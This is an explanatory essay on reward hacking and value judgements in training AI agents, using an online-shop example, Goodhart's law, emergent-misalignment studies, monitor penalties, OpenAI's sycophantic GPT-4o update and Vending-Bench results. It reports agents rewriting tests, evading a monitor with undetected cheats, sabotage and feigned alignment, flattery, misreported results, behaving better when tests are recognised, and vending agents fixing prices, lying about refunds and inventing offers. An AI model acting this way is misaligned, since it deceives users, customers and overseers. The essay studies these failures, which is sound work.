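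If the hospital changes its accounting system and now needs an invoice in every box, someone can edit one line of a written rule and the next order will be correct. A model trained on the old orders has learned to leave the invoice out, and the shop would need about 1,500 more orders to have a 95% chance of receiving at least one example of the new practice.

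## When the score and the goal come apart

An agent that never encounters the hospital's invoice rule fails to learn it. A flawed score can do more damage because the agent gets plenty of feedback and learns the wrong thing from it.

The online shop's owner wants every customer to pay once per order, but training rewards the agent for passing a set of tests. The test result is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Nearly every reward is a proxy, and many work well. For example, most repairs that pass good tests do fix the bug. Reward hacking occurs when an agent exploits the difference between the proxy and what people want.

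Agents can raise their score without achieving the goal in several ways. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a test for agents that do machine-learning work. It covers tampering with the scoring program and looking at data that should stay hidden. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also includes subtler shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or guessing an answer from stray information around the task.

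### Hacks, mistakes and bad instructions

Four agents could disappoint the shop's owner for four different reasons:

- An agent that can't find the double-charging bug lacks skill. The tests fail, and it correctly earns 0.
- An agent that fixes the bug but unknowingly breaks refunds has made an honest error. If no test covers refunds, it earns 1.
- An agent that rewrites the failing test so that it always passes has hacked the reward. It also earns 1.
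- An agent that blocks every second payment, because the owner told it to "stop second charges", has followed a badly stated goal. Customers who want another lamp can't buy one, and even a perfect test of the owner's instruction would miss the problem.

Training reinforces the behavior that broke refunds as much as it reinforces rewriting the test, because both earned a score of 1. An agent can therefore learn to cheat habitually without intending to deceive. The developer still needs to know what caused a failure, because practice may help an agent that lacks skill, but fixing a bad instruction requires talking to the owner.

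It is hard to tell from scores alone whether an agent cheated or made an honest mistake. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gave each of about 750 coding problems a deliberately flawed verifier, and also checked the agent's work with a secure one. Many of the programs that passed only the flawed verifier were honest attempts with bugs that its few tests missed, so someone has to look at how a program passed before calling it a hack.

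### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The idea, now known as Goodhart's law, applies to any measure that becomes a target.

Suppose an agent writes n versions of a product description, an AI judge scores each out of 100, and the shop publishes the one with the highest score. For 99 versions in 100, the judge's score equals the real quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 90. The other version contains some quirk that the judge overrates, so it gets 100 although its real quality is only 20. The average quality of the published version is

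Q = 0.99ⁿ · 90n/(n + 1) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ) · 20

Here 0.99ⁿ is the chance that none of the n versions contains the quirk, and 90n/(n + 1) is the average quality of the best of n versions without it.

| Versions written | Average score of the winner | Average real quality | Chance that the winner is a judge's error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 46 | 45 | 1% |
| 10 | 84 | 76 | 10% |
| 100 | 96 | 45 | 63% |
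| 500 | 100 | 20 | 99% |

Choosing by score helps a great deal with ten versions, but with a hundred, the published description is on average no better than a single unselected one, although its score has more than doubled. The judge is as accurate as before, but the shop now selects the rare descriptions that the judge scores too highly.

This reversal comes from rare, large scoring errors, such as a loophole that earns full marks for useless work. If quality and the judge's errors were instead independent and followed the same bell curve, half of the winner's lead over the average would be error, but the winner's real quality would still rise with every extra attempt.

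Training selects for high scores much more strongly than the shop does. The AppWorld agent made 259,200 attempts during training. At a rate of once per thousand attempts, it would stumble on a loophole about 260 times, and more often as training reinforced the behavior.

GRPO can also magnify a small flaw in the reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on simple questions, such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer earned 1, but on some questions each emphatic word, such as "actually" or "indeed", earned another 0.1. Suppose all eight attempts are correct and one contains such a word. Because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which is tiny here, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among seven failures. Once an agent has mastered the real task, only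 the flaw is left to learn from. The model in this experiment did come to use these words frequently.

### Anthropic's production study

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025), gives reason to worry that learning to cheat on tests might cause problems beyond making a model a worse programmer.

The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about several ways to make programming tests report success without a correct program. In one version, they trained it further on synthetic documents describing these exploits, and in another, they described the exploits in its instructions. They then applied reinforcement learning in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, where the exploits worked.

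The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. When they tested it on unrelated tasks, they found that it had also become misaligned in ways nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share its developers' aims while its private reasoning showed otherwise. When it worked as a coding agent on the research project, it tried to sabotage the code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces much broader bad behaviour.

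One possible explanation is that the model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", a hypothesis Golechha, Black and Bloom offer in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. On this account, the outcome depends on how the model understands its own cheating.

After ordinary safety training on chat-style requests, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Three remedies worked better. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misalignment, and more varied safety training reduced it. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but it no longer learns that it is a rule-breaker, and the cheating mostly doesn't lead to wider misalignment.

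Inoculation fits the hypothesis about self-understanding well, but it leaves the cheating in place, so a customer may still receive code that only appears to work. The study can't show how often ordinary training goes wrong like this, because the researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and chose environments where those exploits worked. It does show that faulty scoring of code can affect behaviour unrelated to code.

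### What happened in other laboratories

Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in March 2026 with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, using competition programming problems and the same kinds of exploit. When the instructions described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most training runs. When the models had learned about the exploits only through training on about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

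The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In one of the worst runs, Olmo-7B gave misaligned responses 65% of the time on a test of whether it would frame a colleague, but only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time on three other tests. The documents alone made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found with its own model. Some of the effect may therefore come from what a model reads about cheating. Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit. On the two tests with the largest effects, the highest misalignment rates came from models that had received inoculation prompts, though the researchers ran each prompt only once.

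EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trouble producing any reward hacking. The problems it used contained 26 types of exploit, and their descriptions included clues in the form of log entries or error messages. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for loopholes. In one run, the measure of hacking rose a fifth as fast as the reward.

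The researchers then fine-tuned models directly on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to find loopholes, both Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time, while Qwen did so less than 5% of the time.

Results that researchers from IBM and Notre Dame presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) point the other way. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four games with built-in loopholes:

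- The model could behave safely when a request was written in the style of a test, and unsafely otherwise.
- It graded its own answers, and auditors rarely checked the grades.
- It earned its reward for summaries that shared many words with a reference text, whether or not they were useful.
- It could change the field that held its score.

In nearly every case, models learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Learning one exploit often helped them find others, and models trained on a cheating model's output also cheated more. The cheating tended to appear alongside real improvement, so a developer who watched only the average score could easily miss it.

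IBM Research presents this as broader than ordinary reward hacking, because a model can exploit its environment even when the reward is correct. That description fits the game about writing style, but in the summary game the reward was a poor proxy for the goal.

| Study | How the model could find an exploit | Did it learn to cheat? | Did the behaviour spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or instructions described it | Yes | To deception and sabotage |
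| Golechha and colleagues | Documents or instructions described it | In most runs | Strongly on a few tests, hardly on others |
| EleutherAI | Clues in the task | Very slowly, if at all | After fine-tuning, to new exploits in GPT-OSS but hardly in Qwen |
| IBM Research | By chance, or because it paid from the start | Nearly always | To other exploits and to student models |

Differences in exploration explain much of the disagreement, since an agent has to try a cheat before training can strengthen it. IBM's loopholes were easy to find by chance, and the models in the Anthropic and UK studies already knew what to try, while EleutherAI's models had to work out an exploit from clues. In one experiment, Ward and colleagues first fine-tuned their model until it cheated in 4.7% of attempts, which made the cheating appear more consistently during reinforcement learning. An agent that seems honest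 only because it hasn't found the loophole may start cheating as it becomes more capable.

It is less clear why the spread to other misbehaviour is uneven. Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised only a few exploits, or may not associate cheating with wrongdoing as strongly as Anthropic's model does. They also used stricter grading, because the original graders sometimes counted gibberish or evasive answers as misaligned. These explanations are largely untested, so it is too early to conclude that emergent misalignment is either a general law or a peculiarity of one company's training.

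### How often current agents cheat

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an independent test by the AI safety company Gray Swan, with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. The test counts tampering with a score, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

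| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from Faisal and the others from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the strongest models cheat least, so training capable agents evidently doesn't have to produce cheating.

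However, the rates depend heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's models through tasks designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Most of Fable's cheating occurred in two environments. The rates also vary with the instructions. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when its instructions discouraged cheating. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate on impossible computer tasks was higher with a similar instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

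A low cheating rate can also mean that the model recognises a test. On one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but only in 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. These are quick, tentative results from one task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. Fable 5.2 also described some of its solutions with numbers that differed from those in its code, so the grader at first seemed to have flagged it wrongly.

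Some behaviour falls outside these measurements. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with a 0.8% rate, because a model can tailor its work to a grader without breaking any rule.

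### Better verifiers and hidden tests

Closing loopholes lowers the error rate, but the rate can rise again if the agent tries more versions. In the product-description example, suppose the shop improves its judge until only one version in 10,000 fools it, instead of one in 100. The highest-scoring of 100 versions is now an error only 1% of the time, down from 63%. But if the agent writes 10,000 versions, the error rate returns to 63%. Better verifiers give developers room for more training, but they also make the remaining loopholes rarer and harder to find. A long run without visible cheating may therefore mean that the verifier is sound, or that the agent has found a loophole the verifier's author never considered.

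Hidden tests help with this by checking work against cases the agent has not practised on. In EdgeBench, they showed that a walking controller worked only from its usual starting position, and Ward and colleagues used one to identify cheating that had earned reward in training. Hidden tests protect less well when information about them gets back to the agent, as it did when an EdgeBench agent worked out hidden answers from detailed error reports. They also protect less well if a developer trains twenty versions of an agent and releases whichever does best on them, because the developer is then selecting for high scores on those tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, hidden cases in an obvious test setting may make it look more honest than it is.

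### Several scores at once

The shop could require two judges to approve each description. If each judge is wrong about one version in 100 and their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same version only once in 10,000. This is as good as the improved judge, and probably easier to build.

It is difficult to make two AI judges independent. If they learned from similar text, they may both overrate the same confident tone. If half of each judge's errors come from a shared blind spot, both wrongly approve about one version in 200, and there is a 39% chance that the best-scoring of 100 versions is one of these shared errors. Their agreement makes matters worse in one respect, because the owner sees two approvals and feels safer. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as a test suite, a security scan and a maintainer's review, should leave fewer shared blind spots than asking several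 copies of one model.

If the developer averages the scores, one badly inflated score can outweigh several low ones. Requiring a minimum on every score prevents this, but it also rejects good work whenever a single judge is too harsh.

### Penalties for detected cheating

Developers can also use a monitor, often another AI model, to look for cheating and take away reward when it finds some. Whether this works depends partly on how often the monitor looks. In a game like IBM's self-grading one, suppose that claiming success earns 1, admitting failure earns 0, and an auditor who catches a false claim imposes −1. If auditors check a share q of the answers, a false claim earns an average of

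(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Lying therefore raises the expected score unless auditors check at least half of the answers. With a penalty of −9, checking 10% is enough. But a larger penalty can make up for rare checks only if auditors recognise the cheating when they check.

Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles by writing a program and a test for it. The model could cheat by writing a test that always passed, by leaving one of the puzzle's rules out of the test, or by solving an easier puzzle. Their monitor recognised only tests that always passed. The model used such tests in most attempts when there was no penalty, but once they were penalised it stopped using them completely and instead left out the rule in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

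A developer who relied on that monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor useful early in training can later fail to detect reward hacking. Cursor's agent found a similar gap when it wrote broken instructions that kept its failures out of the training data.

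Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this either. Two of Golechha and colleagues' training runs differed only in the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The run with the higher penalty produced more reasoning in which the model appeared to work on the problem honestly before cheating. Two runs are too few to establish that the penalty caused the difference, but monitors that depend on the reasoning would miss such cases.

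Ward and colleagues' alternative, GRAFT, keeps the reward unchanged and changes where the model stores what it learns. They add two sets of new neurons to the model. Attempts flagged by the monitor can change only one set, while other attempts can change both. After training, they delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. Because cheating carries no penalty, training does not reward the model for hiding it.

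During training, the Qwen model wrote tests that always passed in up to 38% of attempts. After the deletion, it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor couldn't recognise. On a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, it solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before training. The cheats the monitor couldn't recognise never became common, perhaps because the easy cheat already earned full reward. If so, GRAFT needs a monitor that can recognise the cheat the model finds first. The reinforcement learning experiments used simple monitors and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger agent might begin with an exploit that no monitor flags.

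## Judgements about values

Better verifiers and monitors help when people know what they want from an agent. For some decisions, people don't yet know what they want, or they want different things.

Suppose the online shop gives a full refund on anything a customer returns within 30 days. Nadia buys 40 lamps for a wedding, uses them for one evening and asks for her money back on day 29. The rules allow this, but the shop can now sell the lamps only as used goods, and other customers will pay for the loss through higher prices. The owner thinks the shop should keep its promise. The bookkeeper thinks Nadia has borrowed 40 lamps for free, and that refunding her is unfair to everyone else.

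The agent faces a value-laden judgement, a decision that depends on both facts and what ought to count as good. The agent may not know whether Nadia used the lamps or how many customers would copy her, but it could reduce this uncertainty by inspecting the boxes or counting later returns. If the owner and the bookkeeper agreed on every fact, including what the refund would cost and who would bear that cost, any remaining disagreement would be about values.

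### An argument in four premises

It might seem that an agent could learn such judgements by trial and error, as it learns to fix bugs. There is a simple argument that it can't:

1. Trial and error teaches an agent only through a score.
2. A score presupposes a decision about what counts as good.
3. On some of these decisions, informed people disagree or change their minds.
4. Outcomes alone do not settle the disagreement.

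An agent can therefore learn to carry out a value judgement by trial and error, but trial and error cannot supply the judgement. Because the policy gradient works the same way whichever behaviour is rewarded, the agent will learn to give refunds quickly and politely if the owner rewards them, or become equally good at refusing them if the bookkeeper rewards refusals.

The argument applies only to what an agent learns by trial and error. A language model is also trained on a great deal of human writing about promises and fairness, so it can probably set out both sides of Nadia's case before anyone scores its answers. It can also learn during a job from the owner's explanation, which contains reasons as well as a verdict. An agent may therefore make sensible value judgements without having learned them from scores. But human writing contains the bookkeeper's view as well as the owner's, and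 later training will strengthen whichever one earns more reward.

### Turning people's ratings into a reward

Developers can avoid defining good work themselves by asking people to compare pairs of answers and fitting a reward that predicts their choices. In the usual formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rA − rB))

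Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Suppose 60% of raters would refund Nadia and 40% would refuse. The formula fits these ratings if the reward for refunding exceeds the reward for refusing by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Training then pushes the agent towards the answer with the higher reward. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting model, each answer's ideal probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If the agent starts out undecided and β is 0.1, it ends up refunding 98% of the time, even though four raters in ten disagreed.

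A shop needs a consistent policy, so this may be what the owner wants. But the developer chose to let the majority decide and to use customers rather than staff as raters, and the ratings don't show that those choices were right.

Sometimes there is no majority view to follow. Suppose three people rank three ways of answering Nadia.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
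| Owner | Full refund | Partial refund | Store credit |
| Bookkeeper | Partial refund | Store credit | Full refund |
| Support manager | Store credit | Full refund | Partial refund |

Two of the three people prefer a full refund to a partial one, two prefer a partial refund to store credit, and two prefer store credit to a full refund. This is Condorcet's paradox. No set of rewards can reproduce these majorities, because the reward for a full refund would have to be higher than itself. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards are all equal, so training on them would give the agent no reason to choose one option over another, even though each person has a clear preference.

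Disagreement this clear-cut is unusual, and people agree about many things. Hardly anyone thinks the agent should lie to Nadia about the returns policy, for example. Where informed people agree, ratings can provide a good reward, and the argument is weak.

### Written principles and rubrics

A company can also write its values down. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave, and Claude's constitution does the same for Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes later training aimed at making the model's behaviour fit the constitution. Written principles have an important advantage over ratings, because people can read them, argue about them and change them without collecting new data.

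Principles become harder to apply when they conflict. "Keep your promises" and "treat all customers fairly" are both reasonable, but in Nadia's case they point in different directions. A rubric handles this by giving each criterion a weight:

score = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose the shop gives 5 points for keeping its published promise, 3 for protecting other customers from the cost, and 2 for a clear explanation. A well-explained full refund earns 7 points out of 10, and a well-explained partial refund earns 5. If the shop swaps the first two weights, the partial refund earns 7 and the full refund earns 5. The agent can learn either policy from its rubric, but the shop has to choose the weights.

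A rubric is still useful without a perfect answer to that question. It can separate a clear, accurate letter from a rude or misleading one, whatever the shop decides about the money. It also gives an agent several pieces of information instead of one, as the grading criteria in *EdgeBench*'s professional tasks did. But an agent may learn to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect the rest, for example by adding an explanation that Nadia doesn't need.

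In training, another AI model usually applies the rubric. Developers then need to know how often this judge agrees with experts, and a high percentage can mean very little. Suppose experts approve 90% of the agent's letters. A judge that approves 90% of them at random will agree with the experts 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

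If the judge agrees with the experts 91% of the time, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. That agreement rate is only halfway between the 82% expected from random approval and perfect agreement.

Experts also disagree with each other. If three in five experts would refund Nadia and the judge would too, the judge agrees with the majority but has only a 60% chance of agreeing with a randomly chosen expert. The software maintainers in METR's study likewise rejected some work that their own projects had once accepted.

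In 2026, model judges were still better at scoring some kinds of work than others. METR found, for example, that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which resemble value judgements more closely than most coding tasks do. This is a reason to be cautious about using a model alone to score work on ethical questions. However, a model judge that disagrees with a person on such a question isn't necessarily wrong, since a second person might have agreed with it.

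### Behaviour that a simple reward cannot express

People who agree on how an agent should behave may still be unable to express that behaviour as a Markov reward, the usual mathematical kind. A Markov reward depends on the agent's current situation and action, but not on how the agent reached that situation.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) considers three ways to describe what someone wants from an agent: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. The paper proves that, for each of these, there are cases no Markov reward can capture.

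*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) restates an earlier example with two situations, s₀ and s₁, and two actions. Two policies both take action 2 in s₀, but in s₁ the first takes action 2 and the second takes action 1. Someone prefers the first policy, but neither policy ever reaches s₁. The two policies therefore behave identically and earn the same reward, so no reward can rank one above the other. Similarly, a shop owner might want an agent that would refuse a bribe, even if nobody offers one during training.

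A difference that has no effect during training can still matter once the agent is used in the real world, where someone may offer it a bribe. It is reasonable to ignore the difference if the agent will never leave its training environment.

Fairness can cause the same difficulty in situations that do occur. Suppose Nadia and another customer, Omar, make identical requests. The owner would accept refunding both or refusing both, but not treating them differently. The agent handles each request separately, and its reward depends only on that request. Let c be the reward for refunding Omar and d the reward for refusing him.

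- Refunding both must score higher than refunding only Nadia, so c must be greater than d.
- Refusing both must score higher than refunding only Omar, so d must be greater than c.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. The owner's wish is simple to state, but this kind of reward can't express it.

One way to avoid the problem is to include the earlier decision in the agent's situation. The reward can then be 1 if Omar gets the same answer as Nadia and 0 if he doesn't. Another way is to score the whole episode at the end, as outcome feedback already does for many language-model agents. Both let the reward depend on the agent's history, which Abel and colleagues suggest for later work. This can slow learning, because the agent meets each history less often. For example, ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible histories.

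Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable Markov reward exists and construct one if it does. The algorithms assume a finite environment that the person setting the task knows exactly, so a developer couldn't simply run them on a real shop.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the same question for tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and "modal" tasks, which depend on what could happen as well as what does happen. For example, a shop might require that customers can always reach a human being, even if most never want to.

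These results concern the form of a reward and don't rule out an agent learning fair behaviour. A language-model agent can usually see its earlier decisions, and a verifier can check them for consistency. But the owner could not have learned from the algorithms or from a longer history that Nadia and Omar deserve the same treatment.

### Waiting for the consequences

Perhaps the shop doesn't need to settle the argument in advance. It could refund some customers, refuse others, and see what happens. Silver and Sutton similarly propose that users should correct a reward once they experience its results.

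Seeing the consequences of a decision can settle a good part of many disagreements. If the shop refunds Nadia and nobody copies her, the bookkeeper may stop objecting, but if ten more customers borrow lamps for weddings, the owner may change the rule. Trial and error can therefore improve people's value judgements by correcting the beliefs behind them.

But someone has to decide which consequences to count and for how long. Suppose the refund costs the shop $400 and earns goodwill worth $50 a year, starting now. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor γ for each period of delay. The total value of the goodwill is then

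50 + 50γ + 50γ² + … = 50/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the goodwill is worth $500 and the agent should give the refund. If γ is 0.8, it is worth $250 and the agent should refuse. The owner could learn from the shop's records that the $50 estimate is wrong, but not how much to care about next year.

The consequences also affect different people. A refund that makes Nadia happy may cost every other customer a few cents. Even a complete record of both effects would not show whether one outweighs the other.

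An agent can also change the people who judge it. A user whose assistant always agrees with them may be more satisfied after a year, but less willing to hear criticism. Their satisfaction would then be an outcome of the agent's behaviour as well as a measure of its quality.

### How an update taught ChatGPT to flatter people

OpenAI faced several of these problems in April 2025, when it updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of honesty or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and pushed them towards impulsive decisions.

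OpenAI trains such models with several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

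The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the scores are

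honest: 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer wins when w is above 0.4. Suppose a company adds three signals that all favor flattery to the same degree, each with a weight of 0.15. Any one of them alone leaves the honest answer ahead, but together they have a weight of 0.45 and reverse the result. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem. These numbers are illustrative because OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

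Before release, the combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems.

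OpenAI had to choose between favourable measurements and a few people's unease. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

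OpenAI responded with changes to both its testing and its training:

- It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.
- It committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when user tests look good.
- It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try certain models earlier.
- It promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

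In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. OpenAI also said that one default personality couldn't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, so it planned to let users choose between several personalities and to explore democratic ways of shaping the default.

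In one respect, the update is an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. OpenAI had already decided what it wanted, since its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but it then trained on a score that favored something else. A better test might have caught the mismatch without new thinking about values.

OpenAI couldn't tell from the ratings alone how much weight to give them. People who tried the model liked it, but OpenAI eventually decided that in this case their approval was a poor guide to what was good for them. Many people would agree, especially about users who were angry or distressed. In milder cases, it is less clear when a company should overrule what a user enjoys. Letting each user choose the model's personality avoids imposing one answer on everyone, but it lets users who want flattery ask for it.

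OpenAI's explanation of the cause is plausible, but it is the company's own early assessment. Neither of its two accounts reports results from retraining the model without the new thumbs-up signal, so they don't establish how much that signal contributed.

### A year of running vending machines

In ChatGPT, the problem came from giving too much weight to one of several signals. Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, has money as its only signal.

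An agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates, sets prices and answers customers. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

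The leading models' scores did not rise steadily during 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did much worse than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. It sent about thirty times more money to fraudulent suppliers than Opus 4.7 did, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. Claude Fable 5 also scored below Opus 4.7 in June. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

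In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and transfer money. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Andon Labs also examined how the agents earned their money. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and a model called Mythos Preview formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds, and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies in its review of the year. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon Labs found none of the other misconduct.

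Fable 5 partly returned to the earlier pattern. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model invented a cheaper offer from another distributor to pressure a supplier, and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

Because five runs are few, Andon Labs also used other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that were about coordinating was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

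Opus 5 was less reliable as a partner. It broke 11 truces with its competitors, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). After abandoning one agreement with Kimi K3, it didn't tell the other agent for a week. It also invented competing offers when negotiating with suppliers. It rejected one price-fixing plan because the plan might violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

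Opus 5's treatment of customers is the closest parallel to Nadia's case. Across six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens, because it saw no clear penalty. But Sol still won, so an agent could make the most money without ignoring its customers.

### Was it only a game to the models?

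The agents sometimes recognised that their customers weren't real. Fable 5 justified skipping a payment on the grounds that customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed competitors to coordinate prices. Bluffing in a simulated market may be no worse than bluffing at poker, so these results don't prove that an agent would cheat a real supplier.

Simulation awareness doesn't explain all of Fable 5's conduct, however. The model described price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then pursued it later in the same run, calling it market stabilization. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. It would have had no obvious reason to refuse if it had regarded the whole exercise as a harmless game. Andon Labs speculates that the model may avoid conduct that is easy to detect rather than conduct that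 does the most harm.

Reading the models' reasoning can't fully settle the matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that the model often recognises evaluations and doesn't always mention it. Lukas Petersson, who heads Andon Labs, argues that nobody has shown that AI models can reliably tell a simulation from real business. If they can't, an agent might make the same excuse in a real shop.

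Anthropic judged Opus 5 more favourably, reporting in July that it was the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. This doesn't contradict Andon Labs' findings, because a model can behave well in most situations and badly when it has a profit target, competitors and weak supervision. In the Arena, agents could report misconduct to the management, but they received only an automatic reply and nobody intervened.

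### How much the profit target explains

The instructions probably encouraged the misconduct. In the Arena test of Mythos Preview, they included a threat to shut down less profitable agents, according to a set of notes titled *Andon Labs*. A person given such instructions might also conclude that profit mattered more than honesty.

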